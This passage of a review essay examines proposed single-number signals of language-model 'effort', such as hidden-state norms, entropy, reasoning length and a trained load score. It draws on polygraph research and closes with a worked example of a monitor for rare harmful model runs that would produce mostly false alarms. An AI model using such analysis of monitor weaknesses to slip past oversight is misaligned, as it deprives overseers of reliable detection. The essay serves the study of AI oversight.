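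But the easy and hard tasks came from different datasets. The easy coding tasks were from CoNaLa, a dataset of short Python tasks such as splitting a string into words. The hard ones were from APPS, which contains much longer programming problems. The prompts and answers therefore differ in length, vocabulary and style as well as difficulty. In maths, Lu and colleagues took the easy problems from levels 1 and 2 of the MATH dataset and the hard ones from AIME. MATH goes up to level 5, so they could have compared easy and hard problems within it.

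They also tried focal depths of one, three and five for each model, and reported the one that gave the largest gap between easy and hard tasks. This makes the gap look larger than if they had fixed the depth in advance. The choice of depth can't explain the whole result, because hard tasks also tended to have larger areas with the simple decoder. However, the largest gap was only 1.1 with that decoder, compared with 2.0 with the chosen depths.

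Lu and colleagues support the measure with a proof that confidence rises through the later layers. They assume that updates in those layers push the hidden state towards the predicted token on average, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The measure also doesn't separate effort from uncertainty. If several wordings are acceptable and the model's final confidence is only 0.6, the last layer alone adds 0.4 to the area, and earlier layers will probably add more.

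### Refinement area after fine-tuning

A model's refinement area can change when the model is fine-tuned, or trained further on examples of a task. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on datasets of medium difficulty, and both models became less accurate on almost all the easy and hard tasks. On easy maths problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 52 to 24 per cent and Qwen's from 69 to 55 per cent. The refinement area also fell in most cases, and Lu and colleagues conclude that the models had acquired a "blind confidence" that made them skip necessary thinking.

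But in maths and coding, Qwen's refinement area rose while its accuracy fell. Lu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model had stopped writing explanations and produced little except formulas and code. Since the refinement area is an average over tokens, dropping the easy ones can raise it. For example, if an answer has 5 hard tokens with an area of 4 each and 15 easy ones with an area of 1 each, the average is 1.75. If the model writes only the hard tokens, the average rises to 4, even though the area of each hard token is unchanged.

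When Lu and colleagues added up the area over all the tokens in an answer, the total fell sharply in every case. One of Llama's totals fell from 1,835 to 8.5. A drop that large must come mostly from much shorter answers, so an overseer may learn little more from the total than from counting tokens.

### Layers and human hesitation

There is better evidence that what happens between layers is related to how difficult people find a task. In *Linking forward-pass dynamics in Transformers and real-time human processing*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) compared networks with people on tasks that usually had a tempting wrong answer. For example, many people asked for the capital of Illinois think of Chicago before Springfield. Other tasks involved classifying animals, judging logical arguments and recognising objects in unusual images.

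Hu and colleagues first predicted people's behaviour from the model's final output, including its entropy. They then added measures from across the model's layers, such as the entropy summed over all layers and the layer at which the correct answer gained most. Adding these consistently improved predictions of people's accuracy and of their hesitation, as measured by response times, typing and mouse movements.

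Since the layers improved on a prediction that already used the output, they must contain some information about human difficulty that the output lacks. Hu and colleagues say only that similar properties of a question may help or hinder both people and transformers. A tempting wrong answer could delay both without either making more effort.

### Unpredictable hidden states

Random text is a problem for any measure of effort based on how badly a model predicts the next token. The usual measure is next-token loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This loss is high for random text, even though the text contains nothing for the model to work out.

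*Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction* (Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2025) instead measures how hard it is to predict the model's own hidden states. An extra layer partway through the network turns each hidden state into a code and predicts each code from the earlier ones. The actual code and the prediction are both probability distributions over possible codes, and the hidden-state prediction loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. Training penalises both this loss and errors in predicting the text, so a code tends to contain new information only when that information helps to predict later tokens.

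Zénon's theory of the pupil uses the same formula for information gain, but applies it to a person's beliefs rather than a network's states. Random tokens are surprising, but they don't help predict later tokens, so the loss should be low.

Herrmann and colleagues tested this on sequences from automata. An automaton here is a set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with a token, and it produces text by following arrows at random. Its complexity is the number of bits needed to describe it:

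C = log₂(ways to choose the tokens) + m(2 log₂ n + log₂ v)

where n is the number of states, m the number of arrows and v the number of different tokens the automaton uses. Suppose an automaton has 4 states, 8 arrows and 4 tokens chosen from a vocabulary of 16. There are 1,820 ways to choose the tokens, which takes 10.8 bits to specify, and the arrows take 8 × (4 + 2) = 48 bits. The total is about 59 bits.

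Herrmann and colleagues trained small networks on four kinds of sequence: memorised fragments, output from familiar automata, output from new automata, and random tokens. Next-token loss was highest for the random tokens. Hidden-state prediction loss was high only for the new automata, where the network had to infer the rules from the sequence. They then added their layer to a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. Hidden-state prediction loss was higher for unfamiliar novels and private computer code than for multiplication tables, well-known software licences and shuffled words.

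The measure is less successful at grading difficulty. After Herrmann and colleagues controlled for next-token loss, its correlation with complexity among new automata was 0.37. With the same control, its correlation with the difficulty of maths problems was only 0.079, so it accounted for about 0.6 per cent of the remaining variation. One possible reason is that a long calculation by a familiar method takes a lot of work but requires the model to discover few new rules.

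Correct answers to school maths problems tended to have a higher hidden-state prediction loss than wrong answers to the same problems. On a harder maths test, Herrmann and colleagues looked separately at questions where the model assigned a higher probability to its wrong answer than to its right one. Among these, a high loss was associated with correct answers when the questions were difficult, but not when they were easy. They tentatively suggest that the wrong answers to difficult questions were too simple.

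Their measure also gives a known false alarm when a random sequence appears twice. The network can predict the second copy only by storing the first, so the loss rises. Memorising random digits takes effort for people and widens their pupils, but Herrmann and colleagues want to measure the complexity of the structure a network has discovered, and a random sequence has none.

### Reasoning length and human response times

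The simplest measure is how much a model writes before it answers. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues compared the length of models' reasoning with the time people took on the same problems. They counted tokens rather than timing the models because a model's speed depends mostly on its hardware, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains. The models wrote more on problems that took people longer. Of the seven types of problem, arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, while puzzles with coloured grids took the most of both.

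For DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between reasoning length and human response time averaged 0.57 within a type of problem and was 0.97 across the seven types. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports these figures and reviews the debate that followed. The 0.97 comes from only seven averages, so it has the same weakness as correlations based on five groups. The 0.57 is more impressive, because nobody designed the models to match people's response times.

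Ivan Vankov and colleagues objected that models write at length even about 2 + 2, and that changing the reasoning setting of GPT-OSS-120B barely affected its accuracy on five of six tasks. They suspected that length reflects habits of style learned in training. Marin Dujmović argued that similar behavior doesn't show that two things work in the same way, since birds and cars also behave similarly in some ways. De Varda and colleagues largely accepted Dujmović's point, but replied that the match they found still needs explaining.

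Hu and Wang used arithmetic to test whether reasoning length merely reflects a wordy style. In 47 of 48 comparisons, GPT-OSS models wrote more for the harder version of a sum, such as one with three numbers instead of two. If the models were merely wordy, length shouldn't depend on such details. People take noticeably longer on sums that require carrying a digit when the sums are written in numerals, but not reliably longer when they are written in words. The larger model's reasoning length followed the same pattern. This is fairly strong evidence that reasoning length tracks difficulty, at least in arithmetic.

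They also found that the correlation between types of problem was about 0.89 at every reasoning setting, and concluded that models learn how to divide their effort during training. However, the settings hardly changed how much the models wrote, and made almost no difference in arithmetic, so the experiment can't show what happens when effort changes.

A model can also learn to write long reasoning without adjusting its length to the problem. Hu and Wang describe earlier work in which researchers trained models to imitate the reasoning text of others, and the average correlation between reasoning length and human response times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. The trained models still wrote at length, but the length was a poorer guide to how hard people found the problem.

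### Giving up and carrying on

Kahneman's third test was that a measure of effort should also reflect how hard someone tries on a given problem. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed the data to check this. On the grid puzzles, models tended to write more about puzzles that took people longer, but the correlations were weak (0.16 to 0.30). When Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted longer than their failed ones, while the models' successful attempts were shorter than their failed ones.

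The human pattern fits Brehm's theory that people withdraw effort when success seems out of reach. Some people who failed had made few changes to the grid and others had made many, which suggests that some gave up early while others kept trying. The models did not tend to give up. Among model attempts of similar length, failures contained more words such as "wait" and "actually" than successes did.

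The difference between people and models was less clear in a test of relational reasoning, where one analysis found that successful attempts were longer for both. Each model made only five to eight mistakes on that test, so the results are uncertain. Failed attempts contained more repetition, which an overseer who measured effort by counting tokens would count as further effort.

Reasoning length may not correlate with human response times on other kinds of task. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models with invented words that sound Italian. In one experiment, they chose which of two invented words, such as "enfi" and "mavinchi", was closer in meaning to a real word, such as the Italian for alcoholism. In the other, they chose which of two real words was closer in meaning to an invented one. The paper reports eight correlations between human response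 time and reasoning length, covering two models, two prompts and both experiments. Only one was statistically significant, at 0.28 for OpenAI's o4-mini. None was significant for DeepSeek-R1, the model that had matched people well on the seven types of problem.

One significant result in eight is weak evidence of a relationship. Even if there were no relationship and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be about one in three. But each experiment had only 50 items, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest correlation. In the first experiment, the models also matched people's choices about as often as expected by chance. If the models don't use the sound cues that guide people's intuitions, there is little reason to expect the same items to be difficult for them.

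### Longer answers are often worse

In Chen and colleagues' tests of the deep-thinking ratio, longer answers were usually less accurate, with an average correlation of −0.594. Hard questions probably explain part of this, because they lead to both longer answers and more mistakes. It is fairer to compare answers to the same question, and Chen and colleagues did this by taking majority votes among the shortest and longest halves of each question's 48 answers. The shorter answers did at least slightly better for both models on all four benchmarks. The gap ranged from 0.1 percentage points, for GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA, to 10.6 points, for a small Qwen3 model on a maths competition.

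The wrong answer to the geometry problem illustrates how an answer can grow long without progress toward the solution. After more than 27,000 tokens, the model generates text saying that its assumptions may be wrong and that time is limited, then gives 207 as a guess, while the correct answer is 293.

Longer answers were more accurate in three cases, all with GPT-OSS-120B at its low reasoning setting. Another few hundred tokens may help a model that usually answers briefly, but a model that has already written 20,000 may be stuck.

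## Do the proposed measures agree, and do they isolate effort?

Researchers can't check any of these measures against a model's real effort, because nobody has an independent measure of it. Psychologists have the same problem with anxiety and intelligence, which they infer from what people say and do. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out an approach to this problem called construct validity. Researchers work out what results a measure should give if it tracks the attribute it is named after, then test whether it gives them.

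A questionnaire about anxiety, for example, should broadly agree with other anxiety questionnaires and with doctors' judgements, which psychologists call convergent validity. It should also give similar scores to good and bad readers who are equally anxious, which they call discriminant validity. If it doesn't, it may partly measure how well people understand the questions.

If the norm, output entropy, the deep-thinking ratio and the refinement area all measure effort, they should roughly agree on which tokens, answers and problems take the most effort. They should also stay about the same when only a prompt's length or layout changes.

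### Measures that disagree

Zhang and colleagues raised accuracy by choosing the answer with the largest total norm. But they also found that larger norms go with higher output entropy, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.67, and Chen and colleagues found that lower entropy goes with more accurate answers. Together, these last two findings suggest that larger norms should go with less accurate answers.

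This is not a formal contradiction, because correlations do not carry over from one pair of quantities to the next. If x and y have a correlation of a, and y and z have a correlation of b, the correlation between x and z can be anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = 0.63 for norm and entropy, and b = −0.57 for entropy and accuracy, the correlation between norm and accuracy could be anywhere from about −1.00 to 0.28. So larger norms could go with slightly better answers even if both other correlations held for the same set of answers.

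The selection method also conflicts with the results on length. Its score adds up the norms of every token over the upper two thirds of the layers, so longer answers tend to score higher. But in Chen and colleagues' tests, longer answers were usually less accurate. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues capped answers at 16,384 tokens, which ruled out any as long as the 27,724-token wrong answer to the geometry problem.

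The refinement area and the deep-thinking ratio may disagree, even though both use the provisional predictions of a model's layers. The area is larger on hard tasks, which models fail more often, while the ratio is usually higher for correct answers. On a mixed set of problems, the area could therefore be largest where the model does worst, and the ratio where it does best.

Two invented tokens show how the measures can come apart. Suppose a model is naming the capital of Illinois. Every layer but the last gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.95 and "Springfield" 0.05, and the last layer swaps them. The prediction settles only at the last layer, so the token counts as deep-thinking. But the model is 95 per cent confident throughout, so the last four layers add only 0.2 to the refinement area. Now suppose every layer spreads its probability evenly over 20 suitable adjectives. The prediction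 settles at once, but if confidence means the probability of the top candidate, the last four layers add 3.8 to the area. (This ignores the difference in how the two methods decode early layers.)

Even measures that are nearly the same can give opposite results. Chen and colleagues tested two measures of confidence based on the average log probability of an answer's tokens. One was the average itself, and the other was negative perplexity:

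−exp(−average log probability)

Negative perplexity rises whenever the average log probability rises, so the two measures rank answers in the same order and should produce the same five groups, with the same accuracies. Yet for GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting on AIME 2025, the correlation with accuracy was 0.455 for the average log probability and −0.795 for negative perplexity. The exponential in perplexity greatly stretches the low end of the scale. If the five groups score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, they all affect the correlation, but if they score −100, −4, −3, −2 and −1, the correlation mostly compares the first group with the other four.

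Chen and colleagues also tested self-certainty, which measures how far the model's prediction is from giving every token the same probability. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking on a maths competition, self-certainty had a correlation of 0.745 with accuracy, while low entropy, which is also supposed to indicate confidence, had a correlation of −0.801. Entropy depends mostly on the leading candidates, whereas self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally and so depends mostly on how improbable the model considers thousands of unsuitable tokens.

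### Tokens, answers and problems

Some of the conflicts may arise because researchers compare different things. Zhang and colleagues seem to have correlated norm and entropy across tokens, but their selection method compares different answers to the same question. Lu and colleagues compared easy tasks with hard ones. A relation can hold at one of these levels and reverse at another, as in this table of invented numbers, where each answer has two tokens.

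| Problem | Answer | First token: entropy, norm | Second token: entropy, norm | Average: entropy, norm | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 0.5, 90 | 1.5, 130 | 1, 110 | Yes |
| Easy | B | 1.5, 80 | 2.5, 120 | 2, 100 | No |
| Hard | C | 3.5, 130 | 4.5, 170 | 4, 150 | Yes |
| Hard | D | 4.5, 120 | 5.5, 160 | 5, 140 | No |

Within every answer, the token with the higher entropy has the larger norm. But of two answers to the same problem, the one with the higher entropy has the smaller norm. The relation is positive again between problems, since the hard problem has both higher entropy and larger norms.

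In this table, tokens with high norms tend to have high entropy, but the right answer to each problem has lower entropy and a larger norm than the wrong one. The published findings could therefore all be true of the same model. But a large norm would then indicate an uncertain token, a better answer or a harder problem, depending on the comparison. An overseer who set an alarm at an average norm of 130 would flag both the right and wrong answers to the hard problem and neither answer to the easy one.

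To find out whether real models behave like this, researchers would need to compute all the measures on the same answers and report the correlations separately for tokens, answers and problems.

### The same problem, presented differently

*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) reports the most careful test of whether such measures isolate what they are meant to. It draws on cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s to explain why some teaching materials are harder to learn from than others. The theory distinguishes intrinsic load, which comes from the difficulty of the task, from extraneous load, which comes from how the task is presented. For example, people make more mistakes on a sum when it is surrounded by irrelevant text, even though the arithmetic is no harder.

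Gupta and colleagues built a benchmark, CogLoadBench, that keeps a problem and its answer fixed and changes only the presentation. Some of the problems are short arithmetic word problems. Others are five-step chains in which one invented substance turns into another, and the model has to trace the last back to the first. The rest are analogies in which the model infers a rule for changing a code from a few examples. The table shows the average accuracy of five open-weight models, in per cent, before and after each change.

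| Change in presentation | Arithmetic | Chains | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| More distractors: up to 49 other problems surround the target (19 for analogies) | 89.3 → 75.3 | 93.3 → 78.6 | 75.5 → 38.3 |
| Similar distractors: the other problems share the target's topic | 87.8 → 79.7 | 93.8 → 97.8 | 52.3 → 21.0 |
| Second task: the model must also count the word "the" | 88.3 → 82.2 | 97.2 → 94.8 | 45.0 → 40.8 |
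| Shuffling: sentences from all the problems are mixed together | 89.5 → 55.1 | 97.9 → 83.7 | 49.7 → 18.5 |
| Vagueness: the model must infer a detail, such as who "the first person mentioned" is | 88.9 → 81.0 | 91.3 → 54.4 | 48.6 → 37.3 |

They then tested how well several measures distinguished the harder presentation from the easier one. The next table gives each measure's AUC, averaged over the models. The margin is the gap between the two highest logits, and the Extraneous Load Score is Gupta and colleagues' own measure.

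| Change | Prompt length | Output entropy | Margin | Probe | Extraneous Load Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More distractors | 1.000 | 0.492 | 0.537 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Similar distractors | 0.488 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.777 | 0.924 |
| Second task | 0.787 | 0.623 | 0.583 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Shuffling | 0.500 | 0.606 | 0.603 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Vagueness | 0.487 | 0.545 | 0.544 | 0.641 | 0.705 |

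Output entropy was never much better than guessing. It did no better than chance at detecting 49 extra problems, which lowered the models' arithmetic accuracy by 14 percentage points. Prompt length worked perfectly when the change consisted of adding text and fairly well when the second task added a few lines of instructions, but it was useless otherwise.

Adding distractors lowered the average norm by more than nine times its typical variation between prompts. If a larger norm meant more effort, the models would have been making far less effort on the prompts they found harder. The other four changes shifted the norm by only −0.32 to +0.13 on the same scale.

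The fall in the norm may be due more to the prompt's length than to load. The first token's norm is unusually large, so adding text could lower any average that includes it. Consistent with this explanation, switching to similar distractors without changing their number moved the norm by only −0.11, although accuracy on analogies fell by 31 points. However, Gupta and colleagues measured norms while the models processed the prompt, whereas Zhang and colleagues' claims are mostly about norms while a model generates its reasoning.

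### One score from thirty features

The Extraneous Load Score (ELS) is also a single number, but its authors trained it. They compute 30 features from the hidden states as the model reads a prompt, before it writes anything. Five are norms from different layers and parts of the prompt. Eleven describe how concentrated or spread out the hidden states are, twelve describe how much they change from layer to layer, and two compare the context with the question. A small network turns the features into a score f, and the ELS is

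ELS = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

which is always between 0 and 1. The training examples were pairs of prompts containing the same problem, with a label of 0 for the easier presentation and 1 for the harder one. Each model needs its own ELS. In testing, all versions of a problem were kept out of training together, so the network could not simply recognise the problem.

Gupta and colleagues left prompt length out of the features, but other features can reveal it indirectly. Length may well explain the perfect result for added distractors, but it can't explain the results for similar distractors and shuffling, where length alone did no better than chance.

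The norm is also more useful when labels are available for training. When Gupta and colleagues trained a score on only the five norm features, its AUC was 0.86 for second tasks and 0.84 for shuffling, although neither change moved the average norm much. A trained network can use differences between layers and between parts of a prompt that cancel out in an average. But the score's AUC was only 0.64 for similar distractors and 0.52 for vagueness.

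The ELS should also ignore changes in the difficulty of the problem itself. To test this, Gupta and colleagues wrote harder versions of problems without changing the layout. Instead of giving away 63 stickers, for example, someone gives away 7 boxes of 9. They measured the change in f as a share of the usual gap between easy and hard presentations:

shift = [f(hard problem) − f(easy problem)] / [average f(hard presentation) − average f(easy presentation)]

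The harder versions cut accuracy by 16.9 points in arithmetic and 56.6 points in analogies, but the score shifted by an average of only +6.1 and −6.2 per cent. This is good, though limited, evidence that the ELS separates presentation from difficulty. The shift in arithmetic reached 16.7 per cent for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B. In analogies, Llama 3.1 8B got only 4 per cent of the easy versions right, so its accuracy could not fall much. All the values of f were far below zero, which means the test covered only prompts that scored as very easy to read on the ELS. Difficulty might affect the score more in a long or disordered prompt.

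The labels also record what the researchers changed, whether or not it did any harm. Similar distractors raised accuracy on chains from 93.8 to 97.8 per cent, but the training data still labels those prompts as the harder ones. Gupta and colleagues partly address this problem by fitting a second version of the score to the actual drops in accuracy, separately for each model and kind of problem. Given two changes in presentation, this version correctly identified the more harmful one 86.8 per cent of the time, compared with 70.6 per cent for the original.

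### A kind of load the score has not seen

The ELS did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of load. Gupta and colleagues left each of the five changes out of training in turn, then added back a few pairs of examples. The table shows the AUC for the change they left out.

| Change left out | No examples | 4 pairs | 128 pairs | Fully included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More distractors | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
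| Similar distractors | 0.579 | 0.755 | 0.926 | 0.933 |
| Second task | 0.458 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Shuffling | 0.754 | 0.984 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Vagueness | 0.470 | 0.539 | 0.697 | 0.718 |
| Average | 0.650 | 0.850 | 0.924 | 0.930 |

With no examples, the ELS was slightly worse than guessing at detecting a second task. Four pairs raised its AUC to 0.971, so the features evidently contained the information, but the network had not learned to use it. Vagueness remained hard to detect even with 128 pairs. Different kinds of load can also shift a feature in opposite directions. Hidden states changed more from layer to layer when there were more distractors, but slightly less when there was a second task.

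Gupta and colleagues conclude that no single direction in the features captures every kind of extraneous load. Effort is a broader idea than extraneous load, so one untrained number seems even less likely to capture every kind of effort.

These results also show that one output number can work well when researchers build it for a specific purpose and calibrate it on examples. The ELS is useful because the network learns from matched pairs which differences between hidden states matter. This requires labels, so the ELS loses the main advantage of an effort signal. It also doesn't measure effort, since its designers wanted it to ignore the problem's difficulty.

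A similar score for effort would need pairs with the same problem and presentation but more effort from the model in one. The reasoning settings of the GPT-OSS models come close to providing such pairs. When Chen and colleagues compared those settings, the deep-thinking ratio fell at higher settings, where a measure of effort should rise.

### "Processing intensity"

In *Neural Activation Patterns Across Language Model Architectures*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran six small models on twelve kinds of task, from arithmetic to philosophy. They state that "activation magnitude indicates processing intensity" but did not test this claim.

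Their measure isn't really a magnitude either. It is the plain average of the entries in the last hidden state:

A = (1/N) Σ h(i)

Positive and negative entries cancel in the average, so hidden states of (3, −3) and (300, −300) both score 0. The average can also be negative, as it was for every kind of task when Moghadasi and Ghaderi averaged over the models. They interpret a value of 0.0009 for the model Phi-1 as remarkably low intensity and a sign of successful design, but the value may only mean that large entries cancelled out.

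The measure hardly distinguished between tasks. The averages for the twelve kinds of task ranged from −0.29 to −0.21, while the standard deviation within each kind was between 0.7 and 0.9. Most of that spread came from differences between models; GPT-2 averaged 0.33 and BLOOM −1.84. Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that having only two prompts of each kind is a limitation.

Their clearest finding is that mathematical reasoning had the highest attention entropy, which they say confirms its computational complexity. But their formula adds up the entropy at every token in the prompt instead of averaging it. In a model that reads from left to right, the largest possible total for n tokens is ln(n!), which is 15 nats for 10 tokens and 42 for 20. Their sample maths prompts include a question about a train's speed and travel time, while those for science, which had the lowest entropy, include "Explain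 photosynthesis." The result could easily reflect prompt length, which they could have tested by comparing maths and science prompts of equal length.

### From a signal to a mechanism

An overseer who only wants to predict a behaviour may not need to know why a signal works, but giving the signal a name like "reasoning intensity" makes a claim about what happens inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps from a measurement to such a claim, using examples from neuroscience, where researchers have often gone wrong by skipping a step.

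Different ways of measuring effort can give different results for the same system. For example, changing the formula for the distance between predictions reversed the deep-thinking ratio's correlation with accuracy.

Researchers then have to ask whether they are measuring at the right level. In the prefrontal cortex, information about a task could still be read from a population of neurons after researchers excluded the neurons that individually responded to the task. A study of single neurons would have missed this information. The norm has the opposite problem, because it summarises the whole hidden state and can obscure important changes in a few directions.

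A network can also contain information that it doesn't use. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers could read the category of an object from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it. This matters particularly for the norm, because normalisation removes most of it before the next layer receives the hidden state. The norm could therefore predict hard reasoning even if no later layer uses it.

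Interventions can show that something matters, but they often leave its role unclear. Temporarily silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, yet the birds recover when researchers destroy the region permanently. The immediate disruption came from upsetting other circuits, so it did not reveal what the region itself does. In language models, later parts of the network also sometimes make up for attention heads that researchers remove. Zhang and colleagues' experiment, in which they shrank high-norm states, also leaves the role of those states unclear.

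Gupta and colleagues also tried intervening on the hidden state. They found a direction that predicted harmful load, weakened the state's component along it, and then restored the state's original norm. They tested this on questions about legal contracts and scientific papers, scoring answers from 0 to 100 by how much they overlapped with the correct ones. Scores rose by an average of 0.42 points across 12 combinations of model, dataset and type of load, while changing a random direction lowered them by 0.03. The gain exceeded twice its standard error in only one combination. By comparison, adding many irrelevant documents had lowered scores by 22 to 27 points. So the direction may have some influence on the answers, but the evidence is weak. Any benefit must have come from changing the state's direction, because its norm stayed the same.

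Researchers who know what each part does still have to work out how the parts depend on each other. Mice prepare for a movement with activity in both halves of the brain. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover in time. Each half can therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which experiments on one half alone could not have shown.

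Hu and colleagues recommend checking which parts of an explanation hold across different models and training runs. Some algorithms stay much the same as a language model trains and across model sizes, even when different components carry them out. The size of a model's activations is much less stable. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, it depended heavily on the training set-up.

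## What can an overseer use a single signal for?

Since the 1920s, investigators have tried to catch liars with a machine that measures arousal. According to *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars*, the polygraph continuously records pulse, blood pressure, breathing and how well the skin conducts electricity. Governments have used it to screen whole workforces for spies, much like an overseer would use an alarm on every answer a model writes. Researchers have had far longer to study the polygraph's errors than those of the norm or output entropy.

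### Why fear looks like deception

Polygraph examiners compare a person's responses to different questions, because some people react strongly to everything. Relevant questions concern the matter under investigation, such as whether the person took a file home. Comparison questions concern minor misdeeds that most people would lie about, such as ever having stolen from someone who trusted them. In theory, someone lying about the matter under investigation reacts more to the relevant questions, while an innocent person reacts at least as much to the comparison questions.

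The US Department of Energy, which runs nuclear weapons laboratories, asked the National Research Council to review the science behind this theory. The resulting report, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), concluded that no bodily response is unique to deception. People who fear that the examiner won't believe them can react just as liars do, and so can people who have been falsely accused before. An innocent weapons scientist may well react more to "Have you committed espionage?" than to a question about petty theft.

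The psychologist David Lykken designed a test that avoids part of this problem. In his concealed information test, the examiner mixes a true detail of the crime with false ones, for example by asking whether the thief took $10, $20, $30, $40 or $50. An innocent person has a one in five chance of reacting most strongly to the true amount. The chance of reacting most strongly to the true detail on five such questions in a row is (1/5)⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. The test uses the same machine and measures the same bodily responses, but the inference is much stronger because the false details show how the same person reacts when there is nothing to hide. However, the examiner has to know what happened, so the test can't show whether an employee has committed some unknown offence.

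*Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* (Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues, 2026) used this test on 39 people, about half of whom had staged a theft. A classifier trained on several features of their eye movements correctly classified 37 of the 39. A polygraph examiner correctly classified 30 of 34 and reached no conclusion about the other five. Pupil size alone would probably not have been enough, because in earlier research cited in the paper, pupils widened both when people concealed what they knew and when they revealed it.

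### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council also calculated what would happen if 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, took a polygraph test with an AUC of 0.90. The table shows the results for two thresholds.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 of 10 | 39 | 4.9% |

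Investigators would have to investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies at the lenient threshold. The strict threshold would reduce that to 41 people, but eight spies would pass the test and keep their jobs. An AUC of 0.90 is also optimistic, since the National Research Council found a median of 0.86 in 52 sets of laboratory results and thought that laboratory studies overestimate how well the test works in practice.

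Most of the false alarms occur because spies are rare. Suppose instead that five people had access to a stolen file and one of them took it. With the lenient threshold's error rates, someone who fails the test has a 56 per cent chance of being the thief. A polygraph can therefore be somewhat useful in a criminal investigation but nearly useless for screening, even if it is equally accurate in both. It is probably also less accurate in screening, because the examiner has to ask vaguer questions.

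The Council advised agencies that still wanted to screen employees to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Doctors often follow a crude screening test with a more accurate one, but no such second test existed for spying. The Department of Energy later narrowed its programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. At the lenient threshold, about 3,200 loyal employees would have failed under the old programme and at most 400 would fail under the new one, though any spies among the employees no longer covered would go untested.

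### Making lies harder to tell

Some psychologists hoped to do better by looking for signs of effort instead of fear. Liars often have to suppress the truth, invent something else and remember what they have said. *Lying takes time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) combined 114 experiments and found that people took longer to lie than to tell the truth, by about one standard deviation. In 2006, Aldert Vrij and colleagues proposed widening this gap by giving people an extra task during the interview, which should affect liars more because they would already be working hard.

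Imposing a mental load seems to shrink the difference in response time between lies and true answers. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying* (Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues, 2018) combined 21 experiments that imposed a load on 792 people, for example by having them remember a string of letters or answer in a foreign language. Without the load, true answers took an average of 1,019 milliseconds and lies took 1,205. With it, true answers took 1,054 and lies took 1,201. The load slowed true answers but barely changed the time for lies, so the gap shrank from 186 to 147 milliseconds. Only two of the 21 experiments found a significantly larger gap under load, while eight found a significantly smaller one.

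Psychologists disagree about whether load and similar techniques help people to spot lies. *A cognitive approach to lie detection* (Vrij, Fisher and Blank, 2017) combined studies in which interviewers imposed load, asked unexpected questions or encouraged people to say more. It reported an accuracy of 71 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for ordinary interviews. *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach to lie detection* (Levine, Blair and Carpenter, 2018) reanalysed the data and found a much smaller advantage. Accuracy in the ordinary interviews had been unusually low, and the most favourable results came from the least reliable data.

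In *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?*, Mac Giolla and Luke (2020) put the approach's accuracy at 60 per cent, or 55 per cent after correcting for bias. Observers who knew which cues to look for were right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for those who didn't. Mac Giolla and Luke acknowledge that the published studies may overstate the approach's accuracy, but the difference suggests that making someone work harder helps little unless the observer also knows which cues indicate a lie in that setting.

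### A monitor for rare behaviour

An overseer looking for serious misbehaviour by a language model has the same difficulty as an agency looking for spies, because nearly all runs are harmless. Suppose that one run in 1,000 is harmful, and that a signal exceeds its threshold in 80 per cent of harmful runs and 10 per cent of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged run is harmful is

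(0.8 × 0.001) / (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.999) ≈ 0.008

or 0.8 per cent. These error rates are better than anything that researchers have shown for an effort signal and misbehaviour, yet more than 99 of every 100 flags are false alarms.

A more accurate follow-up check makes a large difference. Suppose a reviewer reads each flagged transcript, recognises 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly marks 1 per cent of the harmless ones as harmful. The table shows the results for 100,000 runs if the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the signal's.

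| Runs | Harmful | Harmless | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the signal | 80 | 9,990 | 0.8% |
| Also condemned by the reviewer | 72 | 100 | 42% |

If the reviewer read all 100,000 transcripts instead, they would find 90 of the harmful runs rather than 72, but they would have ten times as much to read, and only 8 per cent of the runs they judged harmful would be harmful.

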